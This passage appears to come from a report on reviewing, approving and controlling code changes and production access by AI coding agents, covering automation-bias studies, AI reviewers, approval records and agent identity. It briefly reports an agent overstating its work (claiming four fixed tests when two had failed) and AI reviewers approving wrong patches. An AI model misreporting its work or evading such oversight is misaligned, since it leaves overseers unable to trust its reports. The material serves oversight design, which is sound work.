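Experiments give less support to this picture. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review a change and accept or reject a suggested revision included in it. Some suggestions were correct and others were wrong. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the suggestion was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

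The label had no statistically supported effect, but people reviewing complex code accepted wrong suggestions significantly more often, whichever label they saw. Reviewers apparently rely on a ready-made answer when the code is hard to understand, which is when they most need to check it.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) also found that an AI label made no detectable difference to how engineers rated code or its author. In the experiment, 447 Microsoft software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was said to have used AI and whether the author was described as a junior (Level 1) or senior (principal) engineer. The junior label lowered ratings of both the code and its author. Engineers judged identical code to be lower quality, harder to read and less secure when they thought a junior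 colleague had written it.

The study measured how participants rated the code, not how many bugs they found. An engineer could rate two pieces of code equally and still search one more thoroughly. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the researchers counted comments without reporting whether the comments identified the bugs. Neither label changed the number of comments. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

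The label was also easy to overlook because it was part of the text describing the change, and the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed it. At least some had, since written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases with the AI label and only 7 of 236 without it. The label described a person who had used AI, not an agent that had done the whole task. Nearly all the participants themselves used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with Gai and colleagues' study at a large Chinese technology company, where engineers who used AI received lower competence ratings, mainly from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

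The effect of rank matters more for delegated work. When a principal engineer's agent opens a pull request, reviewers may see the principal's name and think better of the code, although the principal may not have written or even read it. The team still needs a record of who delegated the task, because somebody has to own the change, but it could show reviewers that record after their first reading.

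Presentation may sway people too. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a programming puzzle, some with explanatory comments and some without. They then measured how closely each person's own answer resembled the AI's. Comments significantly affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, regardless of their expertise. This measure doesn't show whether people copied mistakes. Still, agents can produce comments and fluent descriptions for every change with no extra effort, so tidy explanations are poor evidence that someone has thought the change through.

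These findings fit the storage-bucket leak fairly well. Separating out the settings, as the specimen policy requires, might have helped, but labeling the change as agent-written probably would not have made much difference.

### Why vigilance falls as agents improve

Better agents make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have fewer chances to find one. The figures below are illustrative, and the detection rates are invented.

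Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 changes from an agent that makes a serious mistake in one in ten changes. The reviewer expects mistakes and catches 80% of the serious ones. The company then switches to a better agent, which makes a serious mistake in one in 200 changes. After months of finding almost nothing, the reviewer pays less attention and catches only 40% of them.

| | Older agent | Better agent, same vigilance | Better agent, lower vigilance | Better agent, lower vigilance, more changes |
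|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious defects | 100 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Defects caught | 80 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Defects that escape | 20 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

The better agent makes the company safer at first, even with a less attentive reviewer, because escaped defects fall from 20 to three. But the reviewer now misses 60% of defects instead of 20%, and companies usually adopt a better agent to produce more code. Once the team merges about seven times as many changes as before, as many defects escape as did originally, and any further increase pushes the number higher.

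Reviewers also learn to skim from daily experience. Suppose a reviewer approves a week's 30 changes without reading them. With the older agent, the chance that all 30 are free of serious defects is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the reviewer would soon find out that skimming is dangerous. With the better agent, the chance is 0.995^30, or 86%, so in most weeks skimming saves several hours and does no visible harm.

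If each review takes half an hour, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours. The company spent just over six hours of review for each serious defect caught with the older agent, but spends 250 with the better agent and the less attentive reviewer. A manager who sees this increase may decide to cut review time, which might be right for low-risk changes. But when a change could expose customers' files, the company may lose far more from a single missed defect than it would spend on 250 hours of review.

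How far vigilance falls is uncertain. Skitka's experiment compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and did not test whether a more reliable aid makes people less attentive. Records of real reviews do not settle the question either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies disagree on whether people's oversight of agents' pull requests is weakening or recovering.

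### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to warn reviewers that an agent wrote the code or that it may contain mistakes, and there is some evidence that this helps. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 students looked for and repaired bugs in AI-written code. Those who knew an AI had written it did better. They also appeared to work harder, using code-tracing tools an average of 4.6 times, compared with 2.8 for the others, although that difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

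By contrast, the much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues found no effect of an AI label, and Skitka's students followed wrong instructions after an explicit warning. The tasks differed. Students in the study by Tang and colleagues had to repair the code, whereas participants in the Singh experiment could accept or reject a suggestion with little effort. A general warning probably also becomes less effective once it appears on almost every change.

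A specific warning may work better, since developers in Tufano and colleagues' study looked where the AI-written review pointed. The specimen policy uses this tendency by requiring each pull request to state what remains untested. However, none of these experiments tested such notes, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged parts will miss anything the note leaves out.

Training has a mixed record. A second study in Skitka's report to NASA, published as *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), reported that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent the bias. A course for reviewers might therefore teach them to question what an agent proposes, but it is unlikely to help them notice what is missing.

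The crews in that study were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. This should worry companies that respond to a failure by requiring a second approval. Two reviewers who read the same summary and see the same passing tests may make the same mistake, and each may also be counting on the other. A second reviewer is more likely to add something if they have different knowledge or a different job, such as checking only permissions.

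Another remedy is for reviewers to write down their own findings before they see the AI's. Tufano and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Their results make it plausible, because developers who started from scratch looked at a wider range of code. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 70% of serious defects and a person working alone finds 50%. If the person just adopts the AI's list, they miss 30 defects in every 100. If the person reviews first and is as likely to find the defects the AI misses as any others, the two together miss only 15. In practice some bugs are hard for everyone, so the gain would be smaller.

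Reviewing code before reading the AI-written review takes time. The AI-written review was supposed to save time, but in the experiment it saved none. A team could review first only when a change affects access rules, customers' data or money. The coding agent's description of its change also contains a judgment of the code. Reviewers need to know what the change is for, but they can learn that from the original task and read the agent's description after the code.

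There is better evidence for making changes smaller and simpler. Singh and colleagues found that complexity made people accept more wrong suggestions, so splitting a difficult change into parts that a reviewer can understand should reduce those errors. However, their experiment compared simple code with complex code and did not test splitting a change, which can also hide how the parts interact. That risk was small for the storage bucket, because a reader could have understood the new access rule on its own.

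The remaining proposal is to plant defects, much as airports add images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays to keep screeners alert. If a team added 50 planted defects to the better agent's 1,000 changes, the reviewer would encounter a defect about once every 18 changes instead of once every 200. Researchers routinely plant bugs to measure reviewers' performance, as Tufano and colleagues did, but none of the experiments on code tested whether the practice keeps reviewers alert over months of ordinary work.

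A team that plants defects in work under review must make certain that none can reach production. It should also tell reviewers about the programme, and should not use the results to rank them, or they will spend their effort on spotting the planted defects.

Even if planted defects don't make reviewers more attentive, the company can use them to measure how reliable its reviews are. Suppose the storage-bucket company had planted ten public access rules over the previous year. If its reviewers had caught nine, it would be fair to ask this reviewer why they missed a mistake that colleagues normally catch. If they had caught three, the company would have known for months that review was unlikely to stop such a change, and whoever kept relying on it would have more to answer for than the reviewer.

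## Reviewing, approving and recording an agent's change

If reviewers would catch only three out of ten public access rules, telling them to concentrate won't make review safe. A company has more control over what reaches a reviewer, who may approve it and what the approver writes down than over how well reviewers concentrate. Controls on any of these three could have revealed the public bucket before it went live.

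### What the delegating engineer supplies

Engineers need to prepare for review before the agent starts work, because agents seldom provide the information a reviewer needs unless asked. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave Claude models ten small tasks in a practice codebase, such as fixing a bug or adding a missing test. Some runs began with an ordinary bug report, and others with a "delegation contract" that set out the task, the files the agent could change, the evidence it had to return and the criteria for accepting the work.

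All 64 runs produced correct work, so the contract did not affect quality, but it greatly changed the agents' reports. With a contract, 93% of reports listed the changed files with reasons, compared with 7% without one, and 80% stated known limitations, compared with none. No agent described the remaining risks until Schmalbach tried a stricter contract that required it. The agents in all four runs with that contract described them.

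The contracts made the runs 38% longer. The reviewers were language models and the tasks were easy, so the study doesn't show that people find more mistakes when they have this evidence. But an engineer who wants to know what an agent left unchecked apparently has to ask. The engineer must then check the answer, because one agent reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing.

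Human reviewers want similar information. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners what they require before they start a detailed review of an agent's pull request. Two-thirds (66.5%) wanted the tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description of the change's purpose, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reasons for postponing a review were a vague AI-written description (64.9%), a very large change that nobody had broken down (51%) and missing tests for changed behaviour (51%). Respondents chose these answers from a list, which may have reminded them of conditions they don't always apply.

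The storage-bucket pull request met the most popular condition, since its tests passed. But it had no named owner, and the instruction behind it left out who should be able to read the files. The delegating engineer could have supplied both in a few sentences.

| What the engineer supplies | For the storage-bucket change |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Restore the upload service's permission to write to the bucket, so that customers can upload documents again |
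| Scope | Change only that permission. Do not change who can read the files. Leave any tidying of the upload code for another pull request |
| Evidence beyond passing tests | A list of who could read and write before the change and who can afterwards, and the result of trying to download a file as a stranger |
| Owner | The delegating engineer, by name, who will answer questions now and deal with faults after release |

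The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the change. Rahman and colleagues collected 171 usable suggestions for team rules, and a third of them asked for evidence suited to the type of change. One respondent would require a generated database change to come with the database's plan for running it, the size of the table it was tested on and a note on how to undo it. For an access rule, the before-and-after list serves a similar purpose, because "anyone on the internet" would have stood out among two or three names.

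### What the reviewer does

The reviewer's first job is to check that the request contains these things, and to return it if it doesn't. This takes a minute or two and needs no judgement about the code.

Next the reviewer works through the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues report that 55.2% of practitioners considered their own reasoning through critical cases enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They relied less on test coverage when AI had written the code. For the storage bucket, the critical cases are a customer requesting their own file, a customer requesting someone else's, and a stranger requesting any file. A reviewer could have checked all three against the new access rule in a few minutes and found that it let the stranger in.

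Reviewers need to read the agent's tests too. One respondent used to glance over added tests but now scrutinizes them most, because AI can produce many tests that miss the important cases or can't fail. In the example, the agent wrote the fix and the tests from the same one-line instruction, so the tests had the same gap as the fix. If the reviewer had written even one test, they would have had evidence that didn't depend on how the agent understood the task.

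Reviewers seem to know that passing tests proves little about some kinds of change. When Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners about code tidying meant to leave behaviour unchanged, 52.3% would probably accept it from a person without explanation once the tests had passed, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. The survey may exaggerate the gaps, because the question about human authors always came first and the question about AI emphasised explanation more. Still, the storage-bucket change combined tidying with an access rule, and by these practitioners' standards the reviewer should have asked for an explanation of both.

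The reviewer then asks the owner any remaining questions and sends parts they aren't competent to judge to someone who is. Some respondents wanted a rule for this, such as requiring a specialist to review AI-written changes to permissions. Discussion is also a sign that somebody is thinking about the change. Farrag and Saber cite research by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects. Parts of the software had more defects after release if reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes, for example by approving them without discussion.

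### What happens to agents' pull requests in practice

Practitioners may overstate their own care, so it helps to compare their accounts with records of real reviews. Some of these records show extra work. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds take up reviewers' time, and they could mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code was worse, or both.

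Duma and colleagues, whose work the same paper summarises, found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. When there was a review, automated agents often did much of it, and people tended to steer the coding agent instead of inspecting its code independently. Steering is useful work for an owner, but someone who has directed the agent is no longer an independent reviewer of the result.

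Farrag and Saber report that Peralta and colleagues examined 717 pull requests by hand, drawn from 9,799 that agents had written and people had reviewed. Of those that merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Of those that were rejected, 33.1% showed no visible reason for the decision. Because the sample included only reviewed pull requests, the 5.5% doesn't measure how often nobody reviews an agent's work, and the true figure is presumably higher. However, a person may read a change carefully and leave no trace.

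These figures come from public projects and may make companies look worse than they are. One large collection of agents' pull requests covers 116,211 repositories but only 72,189 developers, so many of the projects probably have just one person working on them and nobody else to review a change. A company with several engineers can't give that reason for skipping review.

### Who may approve

An approver should be someone other than the person who delegated the task. With GitHub's own coding agent, the person who asked for a pull request can't approve it, and if the project requires approvals, someone else has to provide them. But a project has to turn that requirement on. Farrag and Saber found no statement of the default in GitHub's documentation, but inferred from the instructions for enabling the requirement that it is normally off.

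The approval should also cover the version that merges. GitHub can merge a change automatically once the required reviews and tests are complete, which may be hours after the approval. In the meantime, an agent with write access could add another commit without cancelling the automatic merge. Optional settings can prevent an unapproved merge by cancelling old approvals when new code arrives, or by requiring approval from someone other than the last contributor. A company that uses agents should turn both on, since an agent can revise a change at any hour.

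Delays tempt teams to approve early. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google team spread across time zones that approves some pull requests on condition that the tests pass, which saves a 12-hour wait. This is reasonable if the reviewer has read the final code and only the test results are outstanding. Conditional approval would not have stopped the storage-bucket change, which passed its tests. Boonstra also describes "approval fatigue", in which developers facing a constant stream of small requests start to click "Approve" by reflex. Sending them fewer, more meaningful requests is a better remedy than speeding up approvals.

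### How much a team can read

*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported spending a median of only about three hours a week on review. At 400 lines an hour, that would cover about 1,200 lines a week, though difficult code takes longer. This rate is brisk but defensible, since Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), drawing on a study of reviews at the network-equipment maker Cisco, advises staying below about 500 lines an hour.

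The typical change in the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built has 189 lines and would take about 28 minutes to read. A team of eight with three hours each has 24 hours a week, enough to read about 50 such changes once. If the owner also reads every change before asking for a review, as the specimen policy requires, and that time comes out of the same 24 hours, the team can review only about 25. If its agents produced 100 such changes a week, reading each one twice would take every member almost 12 hours, about four times what the median developer spends now.

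Some projects are far beyond what any team could read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The calculation is simple:

- 535,000 lines ÷ 11 days ≈ 48,600 lines a day
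- 48,600 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ≈ 122 hours of reading for each day of work

That is full-time work for about 15 people. One engineer reading for eight hours a day would have covered 35,200 lines, or less than 7% of the total. This estimate uses the length of the old code, and the new version may be longer or shorter. But even someone who could read ten times as fast would have needed 12 hours a day. The supervising engineer's confidence in the result therefore can't have rested on a careful reading of every line.

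### What can stand in for reading every line

Clause 1.03 of the IEEE Computer Society's code of ethics requires an approver to have a well-founded belief that the software is safe. Reading the source code is one way to form that belief, but there are others.

A port is easier to check than most changes because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run the same tests on both and investigate every difference. Bun suits this method because most of its tests are JavaScript and TypeScript programs that run on the finished product, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. Comparing the two versions was therefore the natural substitute for reading every line, and it leaves engineers time to read selected parts, such as code that handles memory or passwords. People had also written many of the tests before the port began, so the agent could not have shaped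 those tests to suit its own mistakes. However, this method misses any difference the tests don't cover.

Most changes are supposed to alter what a program does, so engineers can compare the old and new versions only in the parts that should stay the same. In the storage-bucket example, strangers could not download files before the change and should not have been able to afterwards. Every upload test passed, but an automated comparison of the old and new access rules would have shown that strangers could now download the files.

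In a staged release, a team gives the new version to a few users and watches for trouble before extending it. This can justify approving a change that nobody has fully read if trouble would show quickly, do little harm and be easy to reverse. Roblox's homepage experiments meet all three conditions, while the public bucket met none. Nobody could retrieve the copied files, and a staged release would have given the team false confidence because error rates improved after the change and the first alarm came eleven days later.

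A machine-checked proof can give stronger assurance than any number of tests. It establishes that a program satisfies a precise statement in every case the statement covers, and another program verifies each step. The approver then has to decide whether it is the right statement. A proof that the upload code never crashes would not have prevented the leak of customers' files. An attempt to prove that no anonymous request can read a file in the bucket would have failed, exposing the fault. Access rules are good candidates for proof because they are short and exact. But somebody still has to think of the property to prove, and people easily leave out what seems obvious, as the one-line instruction shows.

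An approver who relies on tests, a staged release or a proof is accountable for that choice. They should know what the check covers, why that is enough for this kind of change and what it would miss. "The tests passed" doesn't meet that standard, but "the tests show that nobody has gained access" might.

### Whether an AI tool may approve

Another response to the shortage of reviewers is to let AI approve changes as well as write them. GitHub announced on 1 September 2026 that Copilot, its AI assistant, could approve pull requests. Smith (2026) explains in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires, as a colleague's would. The feature is off by default. Administrators can restrict Copilot to certain files, and its approval lapses when someone adds a commit. A few days earlier, GitHub had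 extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests from its own coding agent, so one vendor's product can now write a change and review it.

Cursor's product, by contrast, estimates how risky each pull request is and can approve those below the customer's threshold. A Cursor agent with approval rights can also dismiss other reviews, including a person's. Farrag and Saber distinguish such agents from older bots that merge routine updates under fixed rules, such as "accept minor updates if the tests pass". A person has already decided how those bots treat a whole category of changes, whereas Cursor's agent assesses each change individually. The documented record of its approval doesn't show what it assessed.

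The case for AI approval rests partly on how good AI reviewers have become. The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested found 71.9% of known bugs, and each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. People had caught half of the bugs in the benchmark before merging and missed the other half until later, but the researchers chose that split, so it doesn't measure human skill. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. Human and AI reviews together would therefore have caught 82.1% of the total, which is a good argument for adding an AI reviewer.

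It is a weaker argument for removing the person. The agents in the study opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, and they rarely ran the code they were reviewing. In one case, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was meant to do. A coding agent's confident description of its own change could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. People were also better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs.

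Finding bugs is also a different task from deciding whether to accept a change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches (small code changes) for Django, a web framework. All the patches passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' corrected labels. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. No model accepted less than 45% of them at any setting. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong.

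A reviewer like this still helps. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one patch in six is wrong before review, 91.2% of the patches Opus accepts at high effort would be correct, up from 83.3% without a reviewer. That would roughly halve the share of wrong patches, for about 12 cents a review. Some of the reviewer's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable approvals, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the patch got wrong. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product relies on an AI reviewer to control what developers can submit, so they had little incentive to make such reviewers look bad.

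On this evidence, a company should run an AI reviewer on nearly every change, since it costs little and finds bugs that people miss. The reviewer doesn't need the power to approve changes to do this. Yang and colleagues similarly would allow fully automatic operation only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and would leave the final decision on anything consequential to an accountable person.

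If a company allows AI approvals, restricting them to certain files is easier to defend than relying on a risk score. The storage-bucket company could have let Copilot approve changes to documentation but required a person to approve any change to cloud settings. A person would then have reviewed the agent's change, however harmless it looked. A risk score depends on a model detecting the danger, and a model that had no information about the customers' documents in the bucket might have rated a few lines of settings as low risk. However, the file restriction works only if sensitive settings stay in the files where the company expects them.

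Automatic approval also shifts responsibility for mistakes to the person who turned it on, because, as Smith points out, the tool can't answer for them. That person has in effect approved every change the tool will accept, so they should be able to explain the limit they chose and should regularly check a sample of the accepted changes.

### What the vendors' terms leave to the customer

A company that uses a vendor's AI to write or approve code is typically responsible, under the vendor's terms, for whether the output is correct and lawful. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found this arrangement by comparing 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The terms also typically give users whatever rights the vendor has in the output. OpenAI tells users in its terms to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as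 appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms put use of the service "solely at your own risk" and cap the vendor's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid.

Some vendors also expect a customer to compensate them if its use of the tool leads to a claim against them. OpenAI offers some business customers cover for claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. To use that cover, a company may have to show which features were on at the time, so it should keep a record of the agent's settings.

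Treude argues that this arrangement makes sense for a tool that suggests code under close supervision, but is harder to justify when an agent carries out many steps alone. The terms treat everything an agent does as the user's own use of the tool, however little the user directed it. Cursor's terms, unusually, include a clause on code that runs without anyone's confirmation. Farrag and Saber report that this clause makes the user solely responsible for the effects, including for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. No clause covers an agent that approves a pull request.

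Engineers seldom see these terms, which appear when somebody opens an account, often a manager or a purchasing department. The tools rarely remind anyone of the duty to check. The reviewer of the storage-bucket change probably didn't know that the company had agreed to verify the agent's output. A company should turn that promise into a review rule and tell its engineers, because the vendor will rely on the promise after a failure.

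### What the existing records leave out

Suppose the storage-bucket company wanted to show that somebody had checked the agent's work. Farrag and Saber investigated whether the standard tools would let it do so. They collected 121 documents, covering four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's own controls and the terms of seven vendors. They then divided the life of a change into nine events, from assigning the task to deploying the result, and looked for five things at each event:

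- *authority*, meaning who may act
- *execution*, meaning who acted, and under whose name
- *verification*, meaning who must check, and whether the software enforces it
- *consequence*, meaning whether the terms hold the vendor or the user responsible
- *record*, meaning what evidence remains

They call the result an Accountability Event Map. Their main finding is that the terms require users to check an agent's output, but the collected documentation describes no record that anyone has done so, only records that somebody acted. The table applies the map to the storage-bucket change, assuming the company used GitHub and its coding agent.

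| Event | What GitHub keeps | What the company still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the task | The issue and its assignment | Why nobody set a limit on access |
| Approving a plan | Any plan, in the agent's session | Whether anyone read it |
| Writing the change | A signed commit with a link to the session log | Whether the engineer read the code |
| Opening the pull request | The pull request | Whether the engineer was ready to defend it |
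| Running checks | The results, as part of the run itself | Why no test covered downloads by strangers |
| Reviewing | Comments, if the reviewer submits any | Which files the reviewer read |
| Approving | A submitted review | What the reviewer checked |
| Merging | The merge | Whether anyone had doubts |
| Deploying | An approval, if the company requires one | Whether the approver knew the bucket would become public |

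Even controls that require a person to act don't show that the person considered the change. By default, GitHub won't run certain automated workflows on its agent's pull request until someone with the right permissions clicks a button, but that person can click it without reading the code. The study found 15 controls that hold up work until a check takes place, and customers can turn off, leave off or sometimes bypass 13 of them.

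Records also differ between tools. GitHub's agent appears as the author of its commits, with the engineer as co-author. Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the engineer's account and labels them as the agent's. An investigator who doesn't know these conventions could easily mistake an agent's words for a person's.

GitHub's audit log, a central record of activity for organisations, keeps the relevant entries for 180 days and doesn't distinguish an approval from a review that only contains comments. Farrag and Saber conclude that, seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed a change and on what basis. This seems too strong about who endorsed it, since the pull request's page normally still shows who approved it. They are right about the basis, which the page shows only if the approver wrote it down.

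The study has other limits. It examined what vendors had published by 16 August 2026, not what teams do, and GitHub introduced Copilot's approvals sixteen days later. It left out other major agents, including OpenAI Codex. Claims that something is missing from a large body of documentation are easy to get wrong, and later readers disproved five of eight such claims in the researchers' first analysis. The main finding held up when others reread the documents, but nobody tested it as formally as those eight claims. The study also includes no dispute or investigation that failed because a record was missing, so it doesn't show that the gap it identifies has harmed anyone.

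### An approval record for the storage-bucket change

A company can fill the gap itself by asking the approver to write a few lines in the pull request. The table shows what an honest record of the storage-bucket review would have contained, alongside an example of a record that would have justified approval.

| Entry | Honest record of the actual review | Record that would justify approval |
|---|---|---|
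| Version | The agent's full change, with the settings and the tidied upload code together | The exact commit, which contains only the restored permission |
| Written by | A coding agent, model not stated | The agent and model, with a link to the session log |
| Owner | Nobody named | The delegating engineer, by name |
| Read | Upload code fairly carefully, settings file skimmed | Every line of the settings change |
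| Checked | The tests pass and a customer can upload | A customer can upload, and a stranger can neither upload nor download |
| Not checked | Who can read the files | Whether uploads stay fast under heavy use |
| Approved by | The reviewer, relying on the tests | A named engineer who knows cloud permissions |

The middle column, like the specimen policy's note on what remains untested, would have been hard to write without going back to check. No experiment has tested this form, but the agents in Schmalbach's study disclosed remaining risks only when instructed to, and people in a hurry may behave similarly.

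One reasonable objection is that people will fill in the form as thoughtlessly as they click "Approve". Farrag and Saber similarly acknowledge that a compulsory record may be evidence of compliance rather than judgement. A box marked "I have reviewed this change" would certainly invite thoughtless answers. Questions about what the approver checked are harder to answer without thinking, because the answers differ from one change to the next and a colleague can test them. The approver should also write the entries personally. An agent could produce convincing entries in seconds, but they would record only what it predicted a careful reviewer would have done.

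The record should stay with the pull request for as long as the code is in use, because someone may discover a leak long after an audit log has expired. It should also be short enough that people will complete it. For a spelling correction, the version, the owner and the approver are enough. If an AI tool approves the change, the record should name the tool, the limit it applied and the person who set that limit.

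## Giving agents production access and staying on call for them

An ops agent can change a live system without anyone reviewing the change first. When it does, there is no approval record, and whoever granted the agent's access has in effect approved everything that access allows. Setting permissions therefore serves much of the same purpose as approving a pull request, and the people who set them should expect the questions a reviewer would otherwise face.

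### Whose name the logs show

The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it an engineer's credentials, the passwords and keys that identify the engineer to other systems. Suppose the delegating engineer in the storage-bucket example had started an ops agent this way. The cloud provider's log would show the engineer opening the bucket to the public. As *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, when an agent acts with a person's credential, every later log makes the action look exactly like the person's own. The engineer would need the agent's session record to show that the agent had made the change. An engineer who had typed the command could also blame an agent, and nobody could easily disprove it.

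People now commonly share their credentials with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency. An agent with an engineer's credentials can impersonate the engineer and reach everything the engineer can, which is usually far more than one repair needs. Running an agent on a laptop under the engineer's own account has much the same effect.

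Agents' infrastructure work is also often submitted under other names. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed cloud or server configuration. For every pull request openly attributed to an agent, 2.6 others contained agent-written commits but showed no open sign of an agent on the pull request itself. The study identified these through traces in individual commits, such as co-author lines, so work by agents that left no trace was counted as human.

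The alternative is to give each agent its own identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends identifiers that let people establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. An agent's credentials should permit only listed actions, expire after a set time, and be non-transferable. In the storage-bucket example, the log would then show an upload-repair agent acting for the delegating engineer. If the agent's credentials had let it edit only the upload service's own permissions, its attempt to make the bucket public would have failed.

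Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't make it accountable. The engineer who delegated the work still has to explain the task and the access they asked for, but no longer has to explain a command they never typed. This works only if the record names both the engineer and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates checking that the agent is the software it appears to be from checking that a particular user delegated particular permissions to it. The white paper also proposes including the underlying model and its version in the agent's identity, which would help a team find out whether a vendor had replaced the model before a failure.

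Some designs keep the credentials away from the agent altogether. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one in which a person approves a standardised description of an operation. A separate program, which holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. An agent with approval to restart a server could not use that approval to delete a database.

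Companies also need a rule for agents that keep running after the session in which someone started them. An engineer might start a clean-up agent on Friday and change teams on Monday. The Singapore document recommends that organisations decide whether the agent's credentials then expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation. Expiry is the safest default, because whoever renews the access knows they are becoming the agent's new owner.

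No finished standard covers all this yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project on telling agents from people and linking each agent to a user, with automated deployment as one possible use. The project is still open for comment, according to its NCCoE web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

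### Who sets each control

Identity settles who acted. Other controls settle how much damage the action could do, and different people usually set them.

The most important choice is between read-only and write access, and much useful work needs only read access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. A platform team normally sets the most access any agent can have, and the delegating engineer chooses within that limit. If the platform team offers only full control or no access, the engineer can't fairly be held accountable for how broad the agent's access is.

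Backups protect data only if the agent can't delete them too, and a team can't know that a backup works until it has restored data from it. The team that owns the data should answer for preventing the agent from deleting backups and for testing restores.

A staged rollout limits how many customers a bad change reaches. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that collects companies' published figures, reports that Amazon starts a release on one machine, moves to a small region and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Automatic rollback reverses a release that fails its checks. Stripe, a payments company, released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases (18%), though it did not say how many were false alarms. Whoever picks the signals that trigger a rollback answers for the problems those signals miss, such as the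 public bucket, which error rates would not have caught.

Rollback also has limits. It can't recall a sent email, and restoring old code doesn't help if that code needs a database column that the update deleted. For database changes like this, paddo advises teams to add the new version before removing the old one and keep both working for a while.

A stop control lets somebody halt an agent or switch off a feature. The company has to build it beforehand, since adding one during an outage requires the kind of release the team is trying to avoid. It should also work from outside the agent. *Five Primitives* calls checks inside an agent's own process the weakest structurally, because whatever breaks the agent may also break the check. Disabling the agent's identity is a better stop. This is another reason not to lend the agent an engineer's credentials, since cutting it off would also lock out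 the engineer, who may be needed for the repair.

| Control | Who normally sets it | What that party answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only or write access | Platform team sets the maximum, delegating engineer chooses within it | The team for what an agent could reach, the engineer for asking for more than the task needed |
| Separate identity | Platform team | Whether anyone can establish later who acted |
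| Approval for destructive commands | Platform team lists the commands, a named engineer approves each one | The team for gaps in the list, the engineer for the decision |
| Tested backups | Team that owns the data | Whether a restore works, and how much data it loses |
| Staged rollout | Team that owns the service | How many customers a bad change can reach |
| Automatic rollback | Team that owns the service | Which signals trigger it, and whether the old version still runs |
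| Stop control | Platform team builds it, on-call engineer uses it | The team for whether it works, the engineer for using it once they could |

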